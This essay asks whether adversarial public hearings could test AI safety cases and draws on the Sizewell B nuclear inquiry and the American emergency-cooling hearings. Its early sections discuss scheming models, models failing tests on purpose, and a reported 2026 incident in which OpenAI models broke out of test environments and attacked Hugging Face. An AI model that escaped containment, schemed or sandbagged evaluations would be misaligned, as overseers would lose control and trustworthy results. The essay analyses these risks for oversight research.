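# Adversarial public hearings as a way to test AI safety cases

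## What a safety case is and why someone should argue against it

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The developer (the company that builds the system) writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Aerospace, defence and the makers of self-driving cars followed, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

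In an adversarial hearing, opposing parties present evidence and question each other's witnesses before someone who must reach a finding. Britain held a public hearing of this kind from 1983 to 1985 over Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, and objectors cross-examined the applicant's experts. No AI developer has yet had to defend a safety case that way. Whether one should have to, and whether somebody should pay the opponents, depends on what goes into a safety case and who already checks it.

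### The parts of a safety case

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a system was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules gave a company little reason to think through how its own system might fail. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

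Buhl and colleagues name four parts of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough". The scope specifies the model, users, safeguards and period that the conclusion covers. Arguments break the objective down into smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest of them. Test scores alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they justify the conclusion. Engineers often draw a safety case as a chart of connected claims, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, does the same.

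In an invented example based on a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer wants to open a model to anyone with a free account but fears that it could help a beginner shut down a power grid.

- Objective: the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- Claim A: the model could cause such an event only if it can break into a well-defended control network without expert help.
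- Claim B: the model cannot do that.
- Evidence for claim B: testers set the model 100 practice break-ins, and it failed every one.
- Scope: this version with its present safeguards, plus a margin for one year of better prompting and tools. Past that margin the developer must write a new case.

Researchers call this an inability argument: the model is safe because it could not do the harm even if it tried. But if the attempts are independent and equally hard, 100 failures cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. The tests also measure success per attempt, not the yearly chance of mass death. To get from one to the other, the developer has to argue that the practice networks resemble real ones, that the testers got the model's best work out of it, that the model did not fail on purpose, and that no other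 route leads to the same harm. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt one of these claims a defeater.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a real inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deals with scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances). Then the argument, stripped down, is:

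H → (S and A)
not (S and A)
therefore not H

In this bare form the logic is valid, so a critic has to challenge the premises and the terms. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had trouble with the terms straight away. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant some research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which would require very different levels of confidence.

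### Why the author needs an opponent

Barrett and colleagues point to confirmation bias and conflicted incentives in safety cases that developers write about their own models. In the power-grid example, the developer picks the practice networks, decides how many hours to spend trying to get the model to succeed, and decides when to stop. A team that expects the model to fail, and then sees it fail, has little reason to try for another week. Testing also delays the release, and the company stands to lose more if the tests find a problem. The case can therefore come out too favourable even if nobody lies. Barrett and colleagues are also concerned that DeepMind's case relies on the absence of abilities the developer is working to build, because situational awareness and some of the skills that make up stealth make a model more useful to customers.

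There is some evidence that commercial pressure can lead a company to override internal warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent the warning months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the longer text in DT Next, the employees recall the executives replying that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The employees are anonymous, and the story concerns the monitoring of tests rather than a written safety case. If their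 account is right, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of a warning from people well placed to give one.

The developer also knows its system better than anyone else, and Buhl and colleagues see it as a merit that safety cases draw on that knowledge. An opponent who has never seen the test records may raise objections that any insider could easily dismiss. So the argument for having an opponent also supports giving that opponent documents, and probably money for experts.

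Safety cases have long been used, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether they work. They say that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, while critics think they produce false assurance because good cases are so hard to write and review.

### Who asks, who answers and who decides

A safety case can meet four kinds of scrutiny.

| Scrutiny | Who may ask questions | Who must answer | Who sees the documents | Who decides |
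|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Employees whom the developer chooses | The team that wrote the case | People inside the company | The developer's executives or board |
| Regulator's assessment | The regulator's specialists | The developer, where the law obliges it | The regulator; the public sees what the regulator or developer publishes | The regulator |
| External review | Outside reviewers, by agreement or from published material | Nobody, unless the developer has agreed to | The reviewers, as far as the developer allows | Usually the developer |
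| Adversarial hearing | The opposing parties, and whoever presides | Witnesses for each side | The parties, through disclosure, with limits for secrets | The person or panel that presides, or a minister who receives their report |

A regulator with good specialists may investigate more thoroughly than any hearing, since it can ask for new analysis over months or years. But if its staff share an assumption with the developer's engineers, no one in the review has a reason to challenge it.

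In external review, the evaluator and the company negotiate the limits on access and answers. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its systems but told staff to withhold some categories of information, including model architectures. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms that the evaluator Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined. At a hearing, the person who will make the finding sees a witness decline to answer.

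Legal systems differ over who should investigate. In adversarial procedure, used in English and American trials, each side gathers its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's, while the judge mostly listens and rules. In inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, an official directs the investigation and asks most of the questions. Adversarial procedure depends on each side's wish to win, and it works badly when one side cannot afford experts. Inquisitorial procedure depends on the official's diligence and knowledge, and it may miss questions the official does not think to ask. Many proceedings mix the two. In a British public inquiry, an appointed inspector hears the parties question each other's witnesses, may also ask questions, and reports to a minister, who decides.

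### Where AI safety cases stand in late 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing risks from their models, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024. The companies' use of safety cases has been more limited in practice. DeepMind published its scheming case, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it was used in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches for a hypothetical model whose developers can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests, so they can no longer use the simple inability argument. Anthropic has since published risk reports, which are assessments of catastrophic risk that serve the purpose of a safety case without always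 taking its form, and METR has reviewed them.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts) on hold while it checked the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. On 28 September it published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called this ideal "an aspirational north star" and conceded that AI cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

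The proposal includes a small adversarial element. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps:

1. The training team writes the case, covering alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team must reply.
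4. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

Auditors should have enough access to verify the case, and discovering a problem that might invalidate it should trigger a plan to pause the affected runs.

This gives the case a named critic and obliges its authors to answer, which is more than most internal review does. But the critic still works for the company, as do the executives with the vetoes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the vetoes and wanted to extend them to the board and technical staff, so that managers at one level would not hold them all. The critic's job security matters too. That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, according to the three's open letter, *OpenAI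 cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. The researchers dispute this, and warned in the letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning training, not to deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. It also described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before public release.

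Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, doubts that any of this will stop a dangerous model. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a scheme in which outside auditors can halt a company's development until it answers their concerns. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. He would prefer regulation that slows AI development immediately. His objection also applies to hearings, since an inspector with no agreed standard of proof has to improvise one. Cross-examination could at least force the developer to admit in public how much of its case is judgement, but the inspector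 would still have no standard for how much is acceptable.

### Arguing after the fact

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a different complaint, based on safety engineering. It argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, the case begins with the first design work and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards, change the design to reduce them, and record why. The AI literature mostly starts from a finished model and treats it as safe to deploy if the developer's tests find nothing bad. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, where the tests before release are one step among many.

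For AI, a through-life case would cover choices such as changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or checking, before anyone builds a new architecture, whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Without such work, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a conclusion already reached. They also think AI researchers can't justify safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation while dropping what those industries do. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them.

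The criticism is fair for much of the early work, though Buhl and colleagues do mention cases that begin before development and change over a system's life. AI developers also have an excuse that engine makers lack, because they learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the criticism by calling for a case before a reinforcement-learning run starts or continues, and by including checks on the training data and the grading. But by then the developer has normally finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

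Timing matters just as much to a challenger. If a hearing opens when the model is ready for release, challengers can dispute the test results, but the developer has already spent the money and made choices that would be expensive to undo. If it opens earlier, more of those choices can still be changed, but challengers have less evidence to dispute.

Adversarial hearings are worth the trouble if they find flaws in an AI safety case that other scrutiny misses, in time to affect a decision, and without costing too much or revealing too many secrets. Past hearings can provide evidence on this if we compare them with the checks that already existed. A flaw that a regulator had found the year before doesn't count as a benefit of cross-examination, and a flaw found after the decision helps only the next applicant.

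## The Sizewell B inquiry, 1983 to 1985

The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that produced electricity for England and Wales, wanted to build Britain's first power station with a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Such a reactor cools its fuel with ordinary water under high pressure, while Britain's existing nuclear stations cooled theirs with gas. The board had never built or run a pressurised water reactor, and it planned to use an American design that it had modified.

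The board needed the energy secretary's consent for the station and a licence from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the safety regulator, as the junior minister Alastair Goodlad told MPs (Hansard, 1987). The public inquiry concerned only the consent. Its inspector, the barrister Sir Frank Layfield, would hear arguments about cost, need and safety and make a recommendation to the energy secretary, while the inspectorate continued its own assessment of the design.

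### From the first meeting to the decision

Layfield met the parties in 1982 to settle how the inquiry would run. The hearings lasted from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985, according to *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1986), the summary of his report. They took place at Snape Maltings, a concert venue near the site.

The applicant normally speaks first and last at a British planning inquiry. After each cross-examination, the witness's own side may ask further questions to address any weaknesses it exposed. At Sizewell, the objectors questioned the board's experts, and the board's counsel, Lord Silsoe, questioned the objectors' witnesses. The objectors included Friends of the Earth, the Town and Country Planning Association and a countryside charity. Four assessors helped Layfield weigh the specialist evidence.

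The inquiry sat for 340 days, heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection, according to the economist John Kay. Peter Walker, the energy secretary in 1987, gave Parliament the same number of days, and Ridout, in the trade magazine Building, gives the same figures for days and letters. Only Kay gives the figure of 195 witnesses. The inquiry sat about three days a week over 26 months, and the evidence came to some 16 million words, according to Lord Bruce of Donington in the Lords debate (Hansard, 1987).

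Layfield then took 21 months to deliver his report, which ran to more than 3,000 pages and recommended consent. The government published it on 26 January 1987 and, unusually, let both Houses debate it before the minister decided. Walker gave consent on 12 March, more than four years after the hearings began. The station opened in 1995.

### The money that objectors did not get

The objectors asked for public money. At a preliminary meeting on 2 June 1982, John Howell, counsel for Friends of the Earth, argued that the public would trust the new reactor only if they saw it come through a fair and thorough inquiry. Nobody would think the inquiry fair, he said, if the objectors had to face an opponent as rich as the board without help, so funding them was in the board's interest as well as theirs.

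Layfield passed the objectors' arguments for public funding to Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary. On 26 July 1982, Lawson told the Commons that he had received Layfield's letter and would consider it, though he had already made his own views known (Hansard, 1982). Later that year he refused the funding. His written answer in Hansard gives only the decision. He set out his reasons in a letter to Layfield, which he placed in the Commons library. The objectors at Sizewell therefore paid their own costs, unlike the challengers at Canada's Berger inquiry into a northern pipeline a few years earlier.

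Kay's account offers a reason for refusing the groups public money, though he does not make that argument himself. He thought that the national campaign groups had nothing useful to contribute on the business case and did not want to sharpen their objections. When Layfield and his economic assessor hired consultants to help with the imbalance in expertise, the groups seemed to find them more threatening than useful. If he is right, public money might have paid for longer speeches without improving the groups' questions.

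But Kay also describes a glaring gap in knowledge between the two sides, and the obvious way to narrow it is to fund experts. His conclusion that the station made no economic sense was close to what those groups were telling MPs in 1987. Jack Thompson, a Labour MP who opposed the station, told the Commons that some smaller organisations had withdrawn or cut back their cases because they ran out of money (Hansard, 1987). He said the board had spent more than £5 million on the inquiry, or roughly £15,000 for each sitting day. Thompson was not neutral, but he could cite the paragraphs where Layfield dealt with the complaint.

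The official cost of the inquiry was about £2.5 million, which was paid by the energy department or recoverable from the board. The energy minister Brian Wilson told MPs that the full cost, including the parties' spending, was several times that (Hansard, 2002). The official side did some of the challenging itself. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988), in *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry*, describe investigatory methods that the inquiry team added to the usual adversarial procedure. *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, a paper in *Energy Policy* from the time of the hearings, compares the result to a commission of investigation.

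Layfield brought in the Cambridge Energy Research Group to compare the costs of nuclear power and coal, which gave him an analysis that came from neither the board nor its opponents. On safety, he relied on his assessors and on what the parties chose to argue. He admitted in chapter 108 of his report that the examination of safety "was not exhausted" and that "many matters were examined only briefly if at all", in a passage the Labour MP Kevin Barron read out in Parliament (Hansard, 1987). With more money, objectors might have taken up some of those matters, or they might have spent it on the arguments they were already making.

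### A hearing on an unfinished safety case

The inquiry had no finished safety case to test because the board had not submitted one. "I was not able to base my conclusions on a final safety case", Layfield wrote. David Steel, the Liberal leader, quoted the line in the Commons debate and said that ministers and the inspectorate had repeatedly promised that the document would be ready before the inquiry ended. The licence came after the inquiry, although Stanley Orme, Labour's energy spokesman, said that the Commons energy committee had wanted it to come first and that the government had agreed.

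| Date | The inquiry and the minister | The safety case and the licence |
|---|---|---|
| January 1983 to March 1985 | Layfield hears the evidence | The design is incomplete, and there is no final safety case |
| December 1986 | Layfield recommends consent | There is still no final safety case |
| March 1987 | Walker gives consent | The inspectorate sees no safety obstacle "of substance" to a licence |
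| April 1987 | | The inspectorate and the board are still finalising the pre-construction safety report |
| December 1987 | | The inspectorate has issued the licence, and the board plans to publish the report, minus commercially sensitive parts |

The March and April entries come from a written answer by Goodlad in Hansard (1987), and the December entries come from one by the energy minister Michael Spicer in Hansard (1987).

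One reason for the delay was a shortage of inspectors. Eddie Ryder, the chief nuclear inspector, told the energy committee in January 1987 that stations already in operation came first, and that "we chose to keep up the standards and delay the new projects". Layfield found another reason in the licensing system. Parliament and the government had given little or no guidance on how to assess safety, and nobody had clearly divided the work between the inspectorate and the board. A regulator's own assessment is likely to miss this sort of flaw, because the regulator is part of the system.

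The unfinished design made it harder for objectors to press detailed questions. A witness can fairly reply that the engineers have not yet settled a detail, and a later version of the design may make a good objection irrelevant. *Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, a journal study of the first year, concludes that the policy on safety review restricted examination of many specific design features and encouraged objectors to take up general issues that were largely insoluble. The study covers less than half of the hearings, but its conclusion is consistent with what Layfield wrote in chapter 108.

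Layfield left some of the gaps to the inspectorate. For example, he wanted it to satisfy itself that there would be no intolerable risk if the station's two generators fell out of step with each other and with the national grid. He also recommended that the board publish its pre-construction safety report. Both requests were sensible, but they meant that any remaining argument would take place outside the inquiry. By the time the public could read the report on which the inspectorate had based the licence, the minister had consented to the station and objectors could no longer cross-examine anyone about it.

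The inquiry may still have changed the station. In *30 years on, Brian George remembers the making of Sizewell B*, an article for the nuclear industry's trade association, Hill writes that the budget was £1.6 billion with a £400 million contingency, and that the contingency paid for changes to the construction design that the inquiry had demanded. He does not name the changes there, so they may have concerned the look of the building more than the reactor.

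### What the questioning changed

Layfield's findings reached Parliament mostly through MPs who used them to attack or defend the station, and who quoted his conclusions but rarely the exchanges behind them. Several safety issues can be traced from a finding to what officials did next, but no particular cross-examiner can be credited.

The best-documented issue is how much risk people should have to tolerate. In a modern safety case, this is the objective, the definition of "safe enough". A reactor can meet a numerical target that nobody has justified. Layfield found that the safety criterion had not been "fully justified". He thought the tolerable level should reflect the public's views as far as practicable, and made a recommendation on the subject. In December 1987 the Health and Safety Executive, to which the inspectorate belonged, was planning to publish a discussion document on tolerable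 levels of risk in the new year. By February 1989 it had given evidence on the question to the inquiry into Hinkley Point C, the board's next proposed station, as Spicer reported in Hansard (1989).

So the inquiry exposed a missing premise, and the regulator's parent body then had to defend its answer at the next hearing. The change came too late to affect the consent to Sizewell B, which Walker had given months before the discussion document was due.

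The inquiry's findings on human error had a more immediate effect. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, but it is much harder to estimate how often an operator will misread the instruments or close the wrong valve. Layfield concluded that such mistakes had a "potentially large" effect on safety and that no reliable method yet existed to quantify it. He recommended that the board not load fuel until at least a year after a simulator for the station was ready for training operators. This recommendation is useful because it turns a doubt about the safety case into a condition that an inspector can check.

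However, the condition did not fix the calculation. A year of practice should make mistakes less frequent, but their actual frequency would still be unknown, and Barron complained that the board and the inspectorate had both avoided the question. By December 1987 the inspectorate had implemented two of Layfield's thirteen recommendations through licence conditions. Spicer's answer identifies the two only by number, so it is unclear from the answer whether the simulator was one of them.

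The questioning about radiation doses to workers affected the inquiry's record more than its outcome. The board planned to keep doses below those in any other country with pressurised water reactors except Switzerland. Layfield called the plans "ambitious" and found that the station's workers might face higher risks than people in most industries with high safety standards. He still recommended consent because he judged that the benefits to the country outweighed the risks.

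Questioning about plutonium seems to have changed nothing. Nuclear fuel produces plutonium as it burns, and objectors believed that some plutonium from the board's civil stations had gone to the United States for warheads. Tony Benn, a former energy secretary, said so as a witness. He told the Commons that Silsoe asked him three times to withdraw the statement and that he refused. On day 333 of 340, the board's counsel was still answering evidence from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament by saying that the board relied on government assurances that none of its civil plutonium had gone to weapons.

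Benn told the Commons that the assurance was a lie, though he doubted that ministers had known the truth. He was a bitter opponent of the station by then, and this is only his side of the story. The dispute was also about the use of plutonium in weapons, not the chance of an accident. But it shows how a safety claim can survive cross-examination when the evidence is an assurance from someone who does not testify. The board's witnesses could say what they had been told, but questioning them further could not establish whether it was true.

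### A safety finding that depended on the price of coal

Layfield's overall conclusion on safety came with an economic condition. He had good confidence that the station would be safe enough to be tolerable, provided that the country could expect enough economic benefit to justify the risk. Two things therefore had to be true before the minister should consent:

- the risk is no higher than a tolerable level; and
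- the expected benefit is large enough to justify that risk.

Steel thought this came close to circular reasoning. It need not be circular, since people accept risks for the sake of benefits, and Layfield treated the first condition as a separate limit. But it meant that an error in the fuel price forecast could undermine the finding on safety.

The inquiry corrected some of the forecasts. Layfield found that the board had significantly overestimated the future prices of coal and heavy fuel oil, and he used a lower coal price than the board or the energy department had proposed. Even so, according to Orme, the Cambridge group's submission convinced Layfield that nuclear power was the cheaper option.

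After the hearings closed, the prices of oil and coal roughly halved, Lord Ezra estimated in the House of Lords. The board's figure for the cost of building the station rose by 11%. In February 1987, a few weeks before the minister's decision, the same Cambridge group reported that governments could no longer rationally base a decision on the belief that nuclear power was cheaper than coal. The group said that the uncertainty was great and the advantage of nuclear power probably small, but it did not claim that coal was cheaper. Steel argued that if Layfield had known all this, by his own logic he might have had to reject the reactor on safety grounds alone.

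David Howell, another former energy secretary, supported the station. He replied that nobody could base a commitment lasting decades on two years of fuel prices, which had fallen and might rise again. This was a reasonable point about oil prices but a weaker defence of a safety finding that depended on a forecast. If prices are as unpredictable as Howell said, the benefit that was supposed to justify the risk is unpredictable too.

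The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 also happened between the last hearing and the report. Orme complained that the report's 3,000 pages did not mention it and that the inquiry should have reconvened. Howell objected that the Soviet reactor was a completely different machine, of a kind that no Western country used for civil power. He was right about the reactor, but Chernobyl also raised questions about what operators do under pressure and how far away people need to be evacuated, which depend less on the type of reactor. The government opened a review of emergency planning after the accident, and Spicer said the review took full account of Layfield's recommendation on the subject.

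### Fair, unequal or wrong

Contemporaries on both sides admired the report. The Spectator's *Decide for Sizewell* (1987) called it lucid and doubted that Layfield had left out any reasonable objection raised in evidence. Lord Bruce, who spoke against a quick decision on the station, commended Layfield's impartiality, and his praise counts for more because he disliked the recommendation. The study of the first year also judged the inquiry objective and accurate, but doubted that it was a useful way to make decisions or involve the public.

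These verdicts are compatible with the complaint that the contest was unequal. The Spectator was writing about the objections that people had raised, and if a group ran out of money before it could present its evidence, even the fairest inspector had nothing from it to put in his report. Lord Bruce himself remarked that Layfield had been compelled to rely on the board's assurances about matters that might have taken years to bring before him.

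Kay goes further and argues that the inquiry came to the wrong conclusion. In his view, the station would have made no economic sense even at twice the electricity price when he was writing, nearly fifteen years after the report. The board's case rested on a computer model of the whole electricity system that used unrealistic assumptions about fuel prices, efficiency and building costs. One of the board's witnesses spoke of "closed expertise", meaning subjects on which only the board was competent to speak. Layfield's job, as Kay sees it, was to adjudicate between the parties' evidence, none of which was much good. Kay would prefer an investigative inquiry with the power and resources to find things out for itself.

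He concedes that he has the benefit of hindsight, but maintains that anyone in 1987 could have foreseen the later changes. His explanation of what went wrong is less convincing than his verdict. Layfield did bring in his own experts on the cost of nuclear power against coal, and they supported the board's conclusion until prices changed. An investigator with more power might have done better on building costs, which the board knew more about than anyone else, but would have been no better able to predict the price of coal in 2000.

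Kay's explanation of how the costs finally came to light may be more useful to anyone designing a hearing. About three years after the decision, when the government was preparing to sell the electricity industry to private investors, ministers and company directors were reminded that they were personally liable for what they told those investors. They withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale and shelved plans for more. By Kay's account, personal liability for misleading statements brought out the costs after 340 days of hearings had failed to do so. This concerns only the station's cost, and Kay does not identify a danger in the reactor that the inquiry overlooked.

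### A new commission with public hearings

Britain may soon hold public hearings on nuclear regulation in a different form. In April 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton to lead an independent review of the rules for civil and military nuclear projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended a single commission to act as the final arbiter of all major nuclear regulatory decisions. The commission would hear regulators, companies and other interested parties in public, subject to national security. It is intended mainly to speed projects up, because the taskforce thinks overlapping regulators are paralysing the industry.

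*Shaking up Britain's Nuclear Sector* (Wald, Tromans and colleagues, 2026), a set of seminar slides by lawyers and industry specialists, outlines how the Commission for Nuclear Regulation would work. The commission would have five members: the chief nuclear inspector, two deputies and two independent people. It would intervene only in significant, novel or contentious matters. Layfield could recommend consent but had no say over the licence. The commission would share the regulators' powers, so a challenger who persuaded it could directly affect the regulatory decision. But three of its five members would be the regulator's own senior inspectors, who would find it harder than Layfield did to conclude that the licensing system was at fault.

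The slides list public hearings among the commission's features but do not mention cross-examination or money for challengers. The review's other recommendations would make it harder to challenge nuclear projects in court. A cap now limits the legal costs that a losing challenger must pay the other side. The recommendations would raise the cap, remove it in some cases of misuse, and limit challenges to large projects to a "single bite of the cherry".

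The government has endorsed the review and says it will legislate to have the commission fully working by summer 2028. Until then, one regulator is to lead on big projects that involve several. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reported in March that the office, today's counterpart to the old inspectorate, was continuing to set up that arrangement, with itself as the default lead. The commission still lacked its legislation in May 2026, when Wald and colleagues gave their seminar.

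## The American hearings on reactor emergency cooling, 1972 to 1973

Ten years before Sizewell, the United States Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, held a hearing on a safety claim about almost every commercial reactor in the country. The claim was that if a main cooling pipe broke, an emergency system would cover the fuel with water again before it melted. The hearing is the closest precedent for one on an AI safety case, because the parties argued about a general technical claim rather than whether to build on a particular site.

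### What the cooling system had to do

A large reactor of the time held about 100 tons of uranium in tens of thousands of long, thin rods, each inside a zirconium-alloy tube called cladding. Water flowed between the rods and kept the cladding at about 600°F (316°C), while the centre of the fuel reached about 4,000°F (2,200°C). If a pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive material in the fuel would still give off enough heat to melt it. The emergency system had about a minute to refill the core. If it failed, the molten fuel could get through the steel vessel within an hour and through the concrete floor within about a day. This description comes from Primack and von Hippel's *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account written soon after the hearings and sympathetic to the challengers.

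Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system at full scale. Engineers predicted its performance with simplified computer programs, and in late 1970 the commission's test station in Idaho checked the programs against a small physical model. The programs predicted that the emergency water would cool the model's core. Instead, escaping steam swept the water out through the broken pipe. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that real systems would fail, but the test showed that the programs on which the safety claim depended could be wrong. More elaborate tests did not begin until 1974.

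Utilities stood to lose millions of dollars for each month that a finished reactor sat idle. A commission task force drew up "interim acceptance criteria" within weeks, and the commission issued them on 29 June 1971. The criteria limited the calculated temperature of the hottest cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C) and limited the amount of hydrogen that hot cladding could produce by reacting with steam. They also required that the core keep a shape that water could cool. According to Primack and von Hippel, every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria.

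As a safety case, the argument would look roughly like this:

- After a main pipe breaks, the calculated temperature of the cladding stays below 2,300°F.
- The calculation does not understate the real temperature.
- Cladding below 2,300°F keeps a shape that water can cool.
- Therefore the emergency system will stop the core from melting.

A manufacturer could get the calculated temperature by running its program. The challengers disputed the accuracy of the calculation and the assumption about the cladding's shape.

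### How a local objection became a national hearing

Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, wanted a public hearing on the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. In spring 1971 he took the idea to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its members learned about the Idaho tests from challengers in Chicago and published a report in July that was covered on the evening television news. In October they published a critique of the interim criteria. Henry Kendall, a physicist, did most of the technical analysis. He knew the physics behind the calculations but later admitted that he had started out unsure of basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

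Some of the best evidence came from the commission's own Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. When researchers there heated fuel rods, the rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below those the criteria allowed. Swollen rods can block the channels that emergency water must flow through. The commission cancelled funding for these experiments in June 1971, the month it issued the criteria. Kendall calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85% of the rods might contribute to blocking 70 to 100% of a channel. After he visited the laboratory in November, one of its directors told the commission's head of reactor development that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

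That month Ford also questioned witnesses about emergency cooling at a local licensing hearing on Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City. The challengers' lawyer asked that Ford question the witnesses himself, to avoid "whispering back and forth", according to a transcript held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission announced the national hearing on 30 November. In December the local board told the commission that it had serious questions about the criteria. Primack and von Hippel treat the board's message as the reason for the national hearing, but it came after the announcement, so a more likely reason is that challengers were raising the issue in one local case after another.

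The commission at first offered only an advisory hearing. After negotiating with the challengers' lawyers, it agreed to base its decision on the hearing record and to let the parties question each other's witnesses. It refused to give challengers the power to subpoena documents or people. About 60 groups and individuals formed the Consolidated National Intervenors. They faced the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and the commission's regulatory staff, who defended the criteria.

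A board of three presided over the hearings, and the commissioners would make the final decision. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, point out that the board members were commission employees. The regulator therefore wrote the criteria, defended them, supplied the board and made the final decision.

The hearings opened on 27 January 1972, took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the commission's notice in the Federal Register of 4 January 1974. Environmental groups paid for the challengers' technical work. Kendall and Ford had spent about $200,000 by the time Primack and von Hippel wrote, and had raised a substantial part of it themselves. That figure excludes spending by the manufacturers, the utilities and the commission.

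### Memoranda and unmarked envelopes

Myron Cherry, a lawyer for the challengers, demanded the Atomic Energy Commission's internal memoranda. Primack and von Hippel write that the commission overruled the hearing board and released most of the memoranda after Cherry's side threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) presents the release as voluntary, since the law protected many of the papers. Both accounts may be true, because an agency can give up a privilege to avoid a lawsuit.

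The staff estimated that the parties received far more than 50,000 pages. Other documents reached Cherry by post in unmarked envelopes. A commission lawyer also mistakenly gave Ford a sheet of hints for witnesses, the tenth of which was never to disagree with established policy.

The challengers learned from the papers whom to question. On 1 June 1971 Morris Rosen, who headed the staff branch for systems performance, and his deputy Robert Colmar had sent the task force a memorandum objecting to the whole approach. They argued that the computer programs could not predict the emergency system's performance well enough to license reactors on the results. At the hearing Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason", and Rosen presented an 80-page critique.

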